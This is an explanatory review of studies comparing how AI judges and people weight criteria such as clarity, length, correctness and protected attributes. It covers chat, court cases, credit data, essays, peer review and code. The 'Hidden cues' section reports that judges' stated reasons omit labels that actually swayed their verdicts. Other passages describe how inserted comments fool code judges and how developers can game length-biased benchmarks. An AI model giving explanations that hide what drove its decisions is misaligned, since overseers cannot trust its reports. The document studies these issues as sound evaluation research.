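In *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4-Turbo score 5,240 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena on 29 properties. They then estimated how much weight each property carried in the users' choices and in those of 32 language models. People were less sensitive to errors than GPT-4-Turbo was, favored answers that supported their own views, and disliked answers in which a model admitted its limits. GPT-4-Turbo put more weight on correctness, clarity and harmlessness.

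GPT-4-Turbo was both scorer and judge, so shared errors would inflate its weights on the qualities it seems to weight more heavily than people do. The general direction of the weights has better support, because Li, Zhou and colleagues also tested it by changing answers. Adding properties that a judge favored raised its scores, and adding those it penalized lowered them. The scores shifted by up to 0.59 points on a ten-point benchmark and 32 points on a hundred-point one.

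### Five criteria and one overall score

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, asked judges on Arena-Hard-Auto for an overall preference and for separate preferences on five criteria, without saying how much each should count. They then correlated each criterion score with the overall score. These are averages over four judges:

| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
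|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

Feuer and colleagues concluded that judges implicitly favor style and completeness, but each criterion's correlation also includes the effect of every other criterion that rises and falls with it. If style and correctness correlate at 0.95 across models, a judge that scores only on correctness will still show a correlation of 0.95 for style. The group's 2025 study found correlations above 0.93 between most of these criteria.

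Correlations can also understate a criterion's weight. Suppose that completeness and conciseness vary equally and correlate at −0.5, because fuller answers are longer. If a judge's overall score is completeness plus half of conciseness, the overall score correlates at 0.87 with completeness and at zero with conciseness. A regression on both criteria would recover the weights of 1 and 0.5.

Each data point is also a model's average over hundreds of questions rather than a single verdict. Most models had nearly identical safety scores, so the data show little about how heavily the judge would weight a real difference in safety.

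A second experiment avoids the problem of correlated criteria. Feuer and colleagues altered every answer of their best-scoring model in one respect and measured how far the model's score fell, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. A sarcastic tone lowered the score by 96 percent, extreme compression by 63 percent, one wrong fact per answer by 13 percent, and repetitive wording by 8 percent. Tone can therefore greatly affect a judge's scores, but the changes differed in size, since sarcasm ran through the whole answer while the factual error could be a single word.

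Neither experiment includes human ratings, so neither can show a gap between judges and people. Their results are therefore compatible with Bridge, which found that judges give length too little weight, because a judge can penalize short answers and still reward length less than people do.

### Newer chat studies

*Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (2024) compared the influence of factors such as length and fluency, and found that models' priorities were closer to people's when the models judged texts than when they wrote them. A model's writing style is therefore a poor predictor of how it will judge.

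*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks text representations into separate features, to find the criteria. Of the features it found, 18 could be reliably interpreted. A logistic regression then estimates how much each one changes an answer's chance of winning, with length and the other features held constant. One feature is whether the answer fulfills a potentially sensitive request instead of refusing it. Its effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5's choices was about four percentage points lower than its effect on people's choices, while other judges were closer to people. This gap is small, and a difference in noise between the judge's and people's choices can also change an effect on probability.

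### Ten models and a human rights court

Weller and Barkett compared models with institutions rather than with individual preferences. Their first benchmark is 1,000 European Court of Human Rights decisions on Article 6, the right to a fair trial. The court found a violation in half of them. GPT-5.4-mini coded each case on 45 yes-or-no cues, such as delay and access to counsel. Ten models decided the cases from structured profiles. Weller and Barkett then fitted separate ridge logistic regressions to the court's decisions and to each model's, using the same cues.

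The cosine similarity between a model's weights and the court's ranged from −0.21 to 0.84:

| Model | Cosine similarity to the court |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.84 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.82 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.75 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.71 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.59 |
| Mistral Large | 0.08 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 0.06 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.06 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.21 |

Neither price nor general benchmark performance predicted the order. The regression fitted to the court's decisions separates violations from non-violations only moderately well. Given one case of each kind, it ranks them correctly 71 percent of the time (AUC 0.714, where 0.5 is chance). Errors in the court's estimated weights therefore limit how similar to the court even a perfect copy could appear, and a split-half check would measure by how much.

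Models whose weights were more similar to the court's also matched its decisions more often, with a correlation of 0.85. This figure uses 30 points, three for each model under different prompts, so it rests on fewer than 30 independent observations. The relationship also nearly follows from the lens model equation. When the cues are standardized and uncorrelated, the cosine between the two sets of weights equals the equation's G. If the errors are also unrelated, agreement has to rise with similarity unless the models differ greatly in predictability.

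### German credit data

The second benchmark is a standard dataset of 1,000 German loans with 20 cues, such as loan duration, savings and age. Weller and Barkett compared five models with this benchmark on 600 of the loans, half labeled good risks and half bad. The last column gives the similarity after the prompt described the weights fitted to the data.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Rated good (%) | Cosine, no guidance | Cosine, weights described |
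|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.5 | 9.2 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 52.5 | 5.5 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 48.8 | 37.5 | −0.04 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 48.3 | 68.0 | −0.03 | 0.21 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 44.2 | 50.5 | −0.25 | −0.06 |

Each model had a consistent policy, but it was nearly unrelated to the benchmark. A regression on the cues predicted the models' decisions with AUCs from 0.91 to 0.94, compared with 0.78 for the labels in the data. The policies also differed greatly from each other, which accuracy alone would not show. DeepSeek approved 33 of the 600 applicants, while GPT-5.4-mini approved 408.

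Weller and Barkett report that similarity does not reliably predict accuracy for credit decisions, because the correlation of 0.77 falls to 0.36 without GPT-5.4-nano. They attribute the contrast with court decisions to the benchmarks, since Article 6 doctrine is public and stable, while old credit decisions mix real signs of risk with social judgments that the law has since partly rejected. But the credit results without guidance also fit the lens model equation. Across the five models in the table, accuracy and similarity correlate at 0.95, and at 0.98 without GPT-5.4-nano. Five models is a small sample, but there is no sign in these results that the two domains work differently.

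The data may explain the low similarity. Ulrike Grömping (2019), in *South German Credit Data*, traced them to loans made from 1973 to 1975 and found serious labeling errors in the widely used version. For example, it lists 963 of the 1,000 borrowers as foreign workers because the codes are reversed. If the models were given profiles with such labels, even a sensible credit policy would look wrong. Grömping also found that "good" and "bad" record whether the borrower kept to the contract. In that case, the benchmark weights describe who repaid, and the study compares the models with loan outcomes rather than with loan officers' decisions.

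### Telling a model the institution's weights

Weller and Barkett tried two kinds of guidance. In one prompt, they described each cue as a strong, moderate or weak indicator, based on the institution's fitted weights. In the other, they showed the model how its weights had differed from the institution's and told it to correct itself.

In the court cases, the first prompt raised the similarity to the court of eight of the ten models. The gain was significant for three: GPT-5.4-nano went from −0.21 to 0.70, Claude Haiku 4.5 from −0.06 to 0.63, and Minimax M2.7 from 0.59 to 0.77. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini, which were already close to the court, each gained only 0.045. TRACE's prompts, which listed criteria without weights, affected accuracy much less consistently. Weller and Barkett measured success against the same weights that the prompt described, so part of the gain could come from copying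 chance errors in those weights.

Self-correction was less reliable. It raised Haiku's similarity to the court by 0.76 but lowered Grok's by 0.35. In the credit cases, after feedback that it had approved too few applicants, Grok rated 99.5 percent of applicants as good risks.

### Protected attributes

Two of the credit cues, foreign-worker status and a combined cue for sex and marital status, are protected attributes, meaning that anti-discrimination law restricts their use in decisions. Weller and Barkett scaled each set of weights to unit length and measured the share on each cue. In the benchmark, the share was 0.16 for sex and marital status and 0.13 for foreign-worker status, similar to the 0.17 for length of employment. The models' initial averages were lower, at 0.08 for sex and marital status and 0.11 for foreign-worker status.

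Describing the benchmark's weights raised the models' average share for the checking account from 0.18 to 0.35, for loan duration from 0.06 to 0.18, and for the credit amount from 0.08 to 0.16. The share for sex and marital status stayed about the same, at 0.07. The share for foreign-worker status fell in four models and rose in none, and its average dropped from 0.11 to about 0.05. Larger shares for some factors automatically reduce the others, but probably by less than a tenth here.

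Weller and Barkett see this as consistent with models resisting the use of protected attributes. One could test that by comparing these attributes with permissible cues of similar weight, such as length of employment or housing. If the models ignored those too, they may have been following only the strongest cues. Weller and Barkett do not report how the shares for those permissible cues changed, but they name this kind of test as a priority.

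A model's stated weights also don't establish how it weights criteria. Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled foreign-worker status highly important in 57 percent of cases, but the weights fitted to its decisions did not show such heavy reliance on it.

For a protected attribute, a smaller gap between the model's weight and the institution's can be a worse result. If the benchmark reflects discriminatory decisions, a model with a cosine of 1 would reproduce them. If it reflects repayment, the weight on sex may be statistically accurate but still illegal for a lender to use. The comparison can show that a model relies on a protected attribute, but the institution's weight isn't a suitable target for correcting the model.

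### Undergraduate essays

Essay marking is closer to the regressions on judges and people, because models and humans mark the same text. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark psychology assignments from three British universities. They measured 33 features of each text, nearly all linguistic, and reduced them to six components. They then fitted the same linear regression, with a term for each university, to the human marks and to a weighted average of the models' marks on 608 assignments.

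The gaps below follow from their coefficients, with standard errors in parentheses. The last column treats the human and machine estimates as independent.

| Component | Human weight | Machine weight | Gap | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich vocabulary | 0.58 (0.14) | 0.73 (0.06) | +0.15 | 1.0 |
| Sentence complexity and readability | 0.01 (0.17) | 0.34 (0.08) | +0.33 | 1.8 |
| Length and information density | 0.98 (0.19) | 0.84 (0.09) | −0.14 | −0.7 |
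| Lexical density versus cohesion | −0.11 (0.22) | 0.01 (0.10) | +0.12 | 0.5 |
| Conversational versus formal style | −0.52 (0.26) | 0.14 (0.12) | +0.66 | 2.3 |
| Informal style | 0.14 (0.41) | −0.11 (0.19) | −0.25 | −0.6 |

Corsi and colleagues emphasize sentence complexity, which significantly predicts machine marks but not human ones. That pattern doesn't test whether the machine and human weights differ, and the gap between them is only 1.8 standard errors from zero. The gap for conversational style is larger and better supported, although neither weight is significant by itself. If the machine and human estimates correlate at 0.3, the two gaps rise to 2.0 and 2.6 standard errors, still below the 2.64 required by a Bonferroni correction for six tests. Both gaps are worth testing in a larger study but are not yet firmly established.

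The components and the university terms explained 38.5 percent of the variance in machine marks and 11.1 percent in human marks. The weights on linguistic features in the table are still of similar size, with length counting slightly less for the machines. The percentages differ mainly because machine marks vary much less overall. By a rough calculation, the regression accounts for a spread of about 3.5 marks in both cases, which is a large part of the total variation in machine marks. Human marks also vary for reasons the features don't capture, which could be the quality of the argument, a marker's inconsistency, or both.

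The relationship also depends on the university. Machine marks correlated more strongly than human marks did with 29 of the 33 features at Manchester Metropolitan and 27 at Cambridge, but with only 14 at Nottingham.

### Peer review

Reviewers for ICLR, a machine learning conference, score each paper on soundness, presentation and contribution, and give it an overall rating. In *Certification under Cheap Generation*, Bichler and Gopal (2026) fitted the overall rating to the three scores in 150,634 human reviews. The weight on presentation was 37 to 41 percent of the weight on contribution. A halo effect could distort these figures, because the same reviewer gives all four scores.

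Qin, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review*, collected ratings from four models on 7,083 ICLR papers and compared them with the average human ratings. They directly estimated how the difference between the two, the model's rating minus the human one, varied with features of the paper. For all four models, this difference was higher for papers with long titles and lower for papers with many formulas, after adjusting for other features and for a text-based prediction of the human rating.

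Title length varies with topic and type of paper, so a gap on it probably reflects something other than a preference for long titles. The gap on formulas has at least two possible causes. The models may give theoretical work less weight than reviewers do, or they may have trouble reading it. PDF-to-text software often garbles equations, so if the models read converted text, they may have seen worse versions of the formulas than the reviewers did.

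Qin and colleagues also varied the instructions for DeepSeek-V3.2. When the model was told to be selective, including by choosing the lower rating when in doubt, the average amount by which its ratings exceeded human ratings fell from 1.46 points to 0.20. Its ranking of the papers came only slightly closer to the reviewers', with the rank correlation rising from 0.377 to 0.387.

These data include model scores for soundness, presentation and contribution, so the regression that Bichler and Gopal ran on human reviews could be run on the models' reviews too. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compared reviews of 300 papers and found that the models' reviews criticized missing baseline comparisons more often than the human reviews did, and computing costs less often. Comment counts like these can't replace the regression, because a reviewer can mention a weakness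 often and hardly lower the rating for it.

### Patterns across domains

Models use a narrower range of scores than people in both essay marking and peer review. At each university, the spread of every model's essay marks was 46 to 83 percent of the human spread. A narrower spread shrinks linear weights, so analysts who work with absolute scores should check the spread before interpreting any single gap.

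Automated judges also seem to give more weight than people do to whether an answer is right or code works. Li, Zhou and colleagues found this in chat with GPT-4-Turbo, and TRACE found it in code completion with four of its 13 judges. Both studies used an OpenAI model as the scorer, so shared errors could have pushed both results in the same direction. The 13 percent penalty for wrong facts in Feuer and colleagues' experiment doesn't contradict these findings, since people might have penalized those errors even less.

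Results for length are inconsistent. Bridge estimates that automated judges underweight it in chat, but error in the judges' scores could explain that estimate. In the essays, people and models gave it similar weight.

Similarity between models also varies by domain. The three essay-marking models all erred in the same direction on 63 percent of assignments, compared with 19 percent expected by chance. On the court cases, some models had weights close to the court's, while others had weights unrelated to the court's. A gap measured for one judge in one domain is therefore weak evidence about another judge or another domain.

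## Deciding what a gap means

On code completions, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini gave less weight to clarity and more to functional alignment than developers did. This could mean that the judges need retraining to value readable code, but other explanations fit the same numbers, and retraining would be the wrong remedy for most of them.

### Six explanations for one finding

The simplest explanation is that the judge can identify the clearer completion but gives clarity less weight than a developer would.

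A second explanation, which Mittal and colleagues suggest, is that the judge lacks context that developers use.

A third possible explanation for the gap is the prompt. The judge's instructions were to choose the completion that fits the code before and after the cursor, and to consider relevance, accuracy and style. Fit is close to functional alignment, and clarity is not in the prompt. The developers had no instructions and inserted the completion they wanted, so they and the judge were doing different tasks.

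The prompt also told judges to ignore length, but developers had no such rule. Suppose developers like longer completions because they save typing, and clearer completions tend to be longer, like the one with the explicit base case in the `stockSpan` example. If clarity predicts length with d = 0.4, and the length weight is 0.5 for developers and zero for the judge, leaving length out of the regression shifts the clarity gap by 0.4 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.2. If the scorer also gives shorter code higher marks for function, the functional gap shifts upward. Length could contribute to both gaps, although the regression's conciseness criterion should absorb some of the effect.

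Scorer error is mainly a problem for the functional gap, because errors that GPT-5.1 shares with the judges push gaps upward. Such errors don't readily explain the negative clarity gap.

Keeping only the cases where the developer accepted the second completion may have inflated the human weights. This selection could make judges seem to underweight clarity, but it would also make them seem to underweight function.

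| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Different priorities | Regress each rater's verdicts on that rater's own criterion scores | The gaps remain, even with full context and different prompts |
| Missing context | Collect verdicts from engineers who see only what the judge saw, and show the judge more of the project | The engineers' weights resemble the judge's, and the judge's weights move toward the developers' |
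| Prompt wording | Ask the judge which completion this developer would insert | The gaps shrink although the judge sees the same code |
| Length | Add the difference in length to both regressions | Both gaps shrink |
| Scorer error | Replace GPT-5.1's scores with human ones on a random subsample | The gaps shrink with the prompt and verdicts unchanged |
| Selection | Have developers choose again with the order randomized, and keep every choice | The human weights fall and the judge's stay the same |

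Several explanations may be partly true, so it is best to run all the tests on the same pairs. The length test takes the least work because it needs no new verdicts. The prompt test needs only new judge runs, and *Bias in the Loop* uses a similar design, keeping the code fixed while changing the notes attached to it. The context test takes the most work because the 30 pairs that TRACE's engineers judged are far too few to estimate ten weights.

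### Why the weights are associations

These tests can only rule out explanations that someone has thought of. The weights would still be associations, because nobody assigned clarity to completions at random. A model that writes clearer code may also add more comments or match the file's style more closely. A positive clarity weight means that clearer completions won more often when the other listed criteria were equal, not that making a completion clearer would win it more votes. Maia Polo and colleagues place the same limit on Bridge's estimates, since they observed features such as length without changing them.

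A controlled edit goes further:

1. Choose pairs in which one completion is clearer and the other is better on function.
2. Rewrite the clearer completion so that only its clarity falls, for instance by replacing descriptive variable names with meaningless ones of the same length.
3. Run both versions on the same tests, and check automatically that they are identical except for the names.
4. Ask people who don't know the purpose of the edit whether the new version is less clear and whether anything else has changed.
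5. Show each human rater either the original or the edited version, chosen at random, next to the unchanged competitor. Show the judge both versions in separate conversations.
6. Compare how far the edit moves the human and judge verdicts.

Suppose people choose the completion 60 percent of the time in its clear form and 45 percent in its unclear form, while the judge chooses it 50 and 47 percent of the time. Making the completion unclear lowered the rate by 15 points for people and 3 for the judge. With 500 verdicts per version from people and the same number from the judge, the standard error of the 12-point difference is at most about 4.5 points.

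The result depends on which response the clear version is compared with. If raters compared the two versions directly, nearly all of them would pick the clear one, because they would lose nothing by choosing it.

A judge might also respond weakly because it is noisy. A second edit that damages function but not clarity can show whether this is the cause. The clarity edit shifted the log-odds by 0.61 for people and 0.12 for the judge. If the function edit shifts them by 1.22 and 0.24, both give clarity half as much weight as function, and the judge is only less consistent. If the function edit shifts both by 1.22, the judge gives clarity less weight relative to function than people do.

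The edit holds length and other correlated features constant, and using new human raters avoids the selection problem. But this design doesn't separate priorities from perception, context or prompt wording, so the experimenter has to vary those as well.

### Controlled edits to code

In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) made edits of this kind to programming contest solutions. They took 200 problems in each of five languages, with one correct and one incorrect human-written solution per problem, and asked six judges whether each solution was correct. They then changed comments, variable names or unused code without changing what the program did. The table shows the percentage of Python solutions that each of two judges called correct.

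| Change | GPT-4o, correct code | GPT-4o, incorrect code | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, correct code | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, incorrect code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7 | 36.9 | 64.2 | 19.3 |
| Comment declaring the code correct | 92.2 | 49.0 | 82.8 | 34.7 |
| Comment suggesting a novice author | 79.6 | 29.0 | 53.2 | 13.2 |
| Comments describing the wrong task | 60.5 | 17.5 | 48.7 | 14.5 |
| Variable names of 24 random letters | 87.3 | 44.6 | 73.0 | 31.0 |
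| One unused function | 77.7 | 32.8 | 60.7 | 19.8 |

The renaming is closest to a clarity edit, because TRACE illustrates clarity with variable names. Meaningless names made both judges more likely to accept the code, whether or not it worked. Across all judges and languages, renaming had this effect in 80 percent of comparisons. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, one-letter names lowered acceptance slightly, but names of two or more letters raised it, and longer names raised it more.

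Moon and colleagues asked the judges only about correctness, and a judge of correctness should ignore variable names, so their result doesn't show that the judges underweight clarity as a preference. The random names also made the code longer, which may have affected the judgments, because adding eight unused functions raised Gemini's acceptance of incorrect Python solutions from 36.5 to 53.4 percent.

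The experiment shows that a judge's view of whether code works can depend on how the code looks. A large weight on function may therefore partly reflect appearance. Asking Gemini to write test cases first reduced some of the effects, but much of the effect of renaming remained. The study had no human raters, so we don't know whether people would have made the same mistakes. All six judges are much older than the strongest models of late 2026.

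### Hidden cues and stated reasons

A judge's explanation of why it chose a response may be wrong, although asking for one would be easier. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges on 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. The researchers attached invented labels to the responses, such as "written in 1950" and "written in 2025", then swapped the labels without changing the text. They measured the shift, which is the change in how often the judge picked the first response. In *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), an earlier version with two judges, GPT-4o picked the first factual answer 72 percent of the time when it had the newer date and 42 percent when it had the older one, a shift of 30 points.

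These are some of the results from the larger study:

| Labels | Judge and material | Shift toward the first label (points) | Reasons that mention the label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Educated or uneducated author | Qwen3-235B, stories | 74 | 13 |
| Written in 2025 or 1950 | Claude 3 Haiku, stories | 71 | 0 |
| Human or language model | Gemma 3 27B, stories | 45 | 1.5 |
| Written in 2025 or 1950 | Qwen3-235B, factual answers | 32 | 57 |
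| Black or White author | Qwen3-235B, factual answers | −3 | 46 |

The models' stated reasons were misleading about what affected their choices. Claude 3 Haiku never mentioned the dates that changed many of its choices, while Qwen3-235B often mentioned an ethnicity label that had almost no overall effect. Gender and ethnicity labels produced only small shifts with no consistent direction. These are net shifts, though, so changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

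Some of these labels could be reasonable evidence. A scientific explanation from 1950 may well be out of date, but preferring a story for its date is harder to defend. The study had no human raters, so it can't show whether judges respond to the labels more than people do. It does show that a judge's written reasons can't replace the tests in the table of explanations.

### The conflict over length

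Three studies seem to disagree about length. TRACE reports that judges reward longer explanations than developers want, while Bridge finds that judges value length less than people do. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) treats a preference for length as a bias to remove.

In the AlpacaEval benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. Dubois and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the judge's preferences with terms for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. They then set the length term to zero and recalculated each model's win rate to estimate how often it would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

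| | TRACE | Bridge | Length-controlled AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 500 coding chats, without requests for explanation | 5,000 chat queries of all kinds and 2,780 rated responses | 805 instructions answered by over 120 models |
| Feature | Clear, detailed explanation, scored by GPT-5.1 | A component combining counts of words, characters and sentences | Difference in length |
| Judges | 13, of which four had a flagged gap | Six in the main analysis | GPT-4 Turbo |
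| Quantity estimated | Judge's weight minus human weight | Judge's departure from a scaled human score | Effect of length on the judge alone |

The AlpacaEval regression contains no human verdicts, so it can't estimate the gap between the judge and human raters. A judge that favors longer answers may still give length less weight than people do. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that people also respond to length, and the original AlpacaEval left it uncontrolled for that reason. They object to rewarding length because model developers can exploit it. Asking the baseline model for more detail raised its win rate against its own standard answers from 50.0 to 64.3 percent, and asking it to be concise lowered the rate to 22.9 percent. With the correction for length, the two rates were 51.6 and 41.9 percent.

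Maia Polo and colleagues tested AlpacaEval's judge, GPT-4 Turbo, in their own framework. Its length gap was −0.90 on Chatbot Arena and −0.49 on BigGen Bench, so the choice of judge doesn't explain the conflict. They attribute the conflict to their use of individual responses, whereas AlpacaEval aggregates results for whole models.

That explanation is plausible. Controlling for length raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the improvement could be chance (p = 0.07). Even a real improvement wouldn't show that the judge overweights length in a typical pair. Some developers may have trained their models to write long answers because those scored higher on the benchmark. Length would then distort the ranking of those models, even if people valued length more than the judge did in other comparisons.

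TRACE measured detailed explanation, which is only one source of length, since an answer can also be long because it contains more code. TRACE's chat rubric has a separate criterion for focus and conciseness, on which no judge had a flagged gap. The developers in TRACE mostly wanted changes to code and may have had little use for prose, whereas the Arena users in Bridge asked about a wide range of topics.

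The three results are therefore compatible, but they don't settle whether judges overweight length. Bridge's estimate could come from error in the judge's scores, and TRACE's from errors that the scorer shares with the judges. AlpacaEval's requests for more detail come closest to an experiment, but they can add useful content as well as length. A better test would add a redundant paragraph to some answers and show both versions to people and judges.

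### How much people differ from one another

A gap between a judge and the average person is hard to interpret without knowing how much people differ from each other. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) measured this on 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages, each scored by three people and five judges. The table gives the average correlation between two raters of each kind.

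| Quality | Two people | Two judges | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality, with requirements that can be checked | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 |

On task quality, judges agreed with people 88 percent as well as people agreed with each other. On the other two qualities, they agreed 58 and 66 percent as well. Human inconsistency alone can't explain these shortfalls, because it would leave a judge agreeing with a person about as well as another person does.

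To be fair to the human raters, the comparison has to measure them and the judges against the same target. The mean of three people's scores is an easier target than one person's, and using it raises the judges' correlation on task quality from 0.418 to 0.519, above the human figure of 0.474. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore also held out one person at a time and compared both that person and the judges with the mean of the other two. On task quality, the average of two judges was slightly closer to that mean than the held-out person was. The researchers estimate that on the other two qualities, averaging any number of such judges would still not match the held-out person.

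These are correlations between scores, and the paper acknowledges that they can't show whether judges miss a quality or give it too little weight. A human baseline for weights requires several raters to compare the same pairs, with a separate regression for each rater. Suppose their clarity weights average 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.4 after removing sampling error. An automated judge with a weight of 0.5 would differ from the average, but if the raters' weights are normally distributed, about one rater in ten would have a lower weight. Comparing two random groups of raters wouldn't reveal this variation, because individual differences mostly average out within each group. TRACE has only one developer's choice per pair, so it can't supply this baseline.

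### Patch review without a shared rubric

Some disagreement between people comes from the lack of a common standard. *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) studied 52 machine-written patches for five bugs at Google. Every patch made the failing test pass, but a patch can do that without properly fixing the bug. Three of the researchers each wrote a rubric for every bug and marked each patch valid or invalid. Their agreement was poor, with a published kappa of 0.307. They disagreed about the cause of the bug, whether unnecessary changes were acceptable, and what a patch needed beyond working code. They also sometimes misunderstood the code.

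| Comparison | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Two people, each with their own rubric | 0.19 to 0.39 |
| The same person with two different rubrics | 0.35 to 0.49 |
| Two people with the same rubric | 0.53 to 0.84 |
| Three new people with rubrics the first three had agreed on | 0.66 |

Changing the rubric made people disagree with their own earlier verdicts almost as much as they disagreed with each other. With only five bugs, the exact figures are uncertain, but the rubric clearly mattered. A gap between a judge and developers who have no rubric may partly reflect the different standards those developers use.

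Shi and colleagues then gave Gemini 2.5 Pro rubrics that people had corrected and tested it on 115 patches for 48 bugs. Its kappa with the human consensus was 0.75 on the patches where three raters had agreed from the start, and 0.57 on all the patches. Evaluating a judge only on unanimous cases therefore overstates how well it would agree with people in ordinary use.

### Whether to correct the judge or the human standard

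The case for correcting the judge is strongest when it is meant to predict what people will choose. Developers have to read and maintain the code they accept, so they are the best authority on how much clarity matters to them. Maia Polo and colleagues argue that corrections should be relative to human preferences, because removing a judge's preference that people share could increase the disagreement. For example, if people prefer longer answers, making a judge indifferent to length could make it agree with them less.

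However, people make mistakes that they wouldn't defend. They may accept a completion after a glance or miss a bug. Dubois and colleagues note that Arena users may respond to surface features more than to factual accuracy. Training a judge to match such choices would teach it the same mistakes.

Researchers can test for this by giving developers more time and the results of running each completion, then asking them to choose again. If developers now give function more weight, the first estimate partly reflected bugs they had missed. If they don't, the low weight may be a real preference, since developers may prefer a clear completion with a small bug they can easily fix to an obscure one that works.

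A shared rubric also reduces careless disagreement, but it reflects the priorities of whoever wrote it. One example rubric from the patch study requires a fix to use a particular C++ feature, so a patch that solved the problem another way would fail. People had to revise 44 of the 50 rubrics that a model drafted, sometimes because a draft demanded details of the reference fix that other valid patches didn't need. High agreement shows that people can apply a rubric consistently, but the rubric may still have the wrong requirements.

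Researchers can avoid hiding this choice by reporting both standards. A study could publish the weights from developers' ordinary choices next to those from their informed choices, and compare the judge with each. But a judge's developer could then advertise whichever comparison looks better, so researchers should name the main standard before they see the results.

For code completions, the best target probably differs by criterion. Where tests can establish whether code works, there is no need to rely on the weight that either the judge or the developers give to function. Clarity has no such test, so developers' informed choices are the better target for it.
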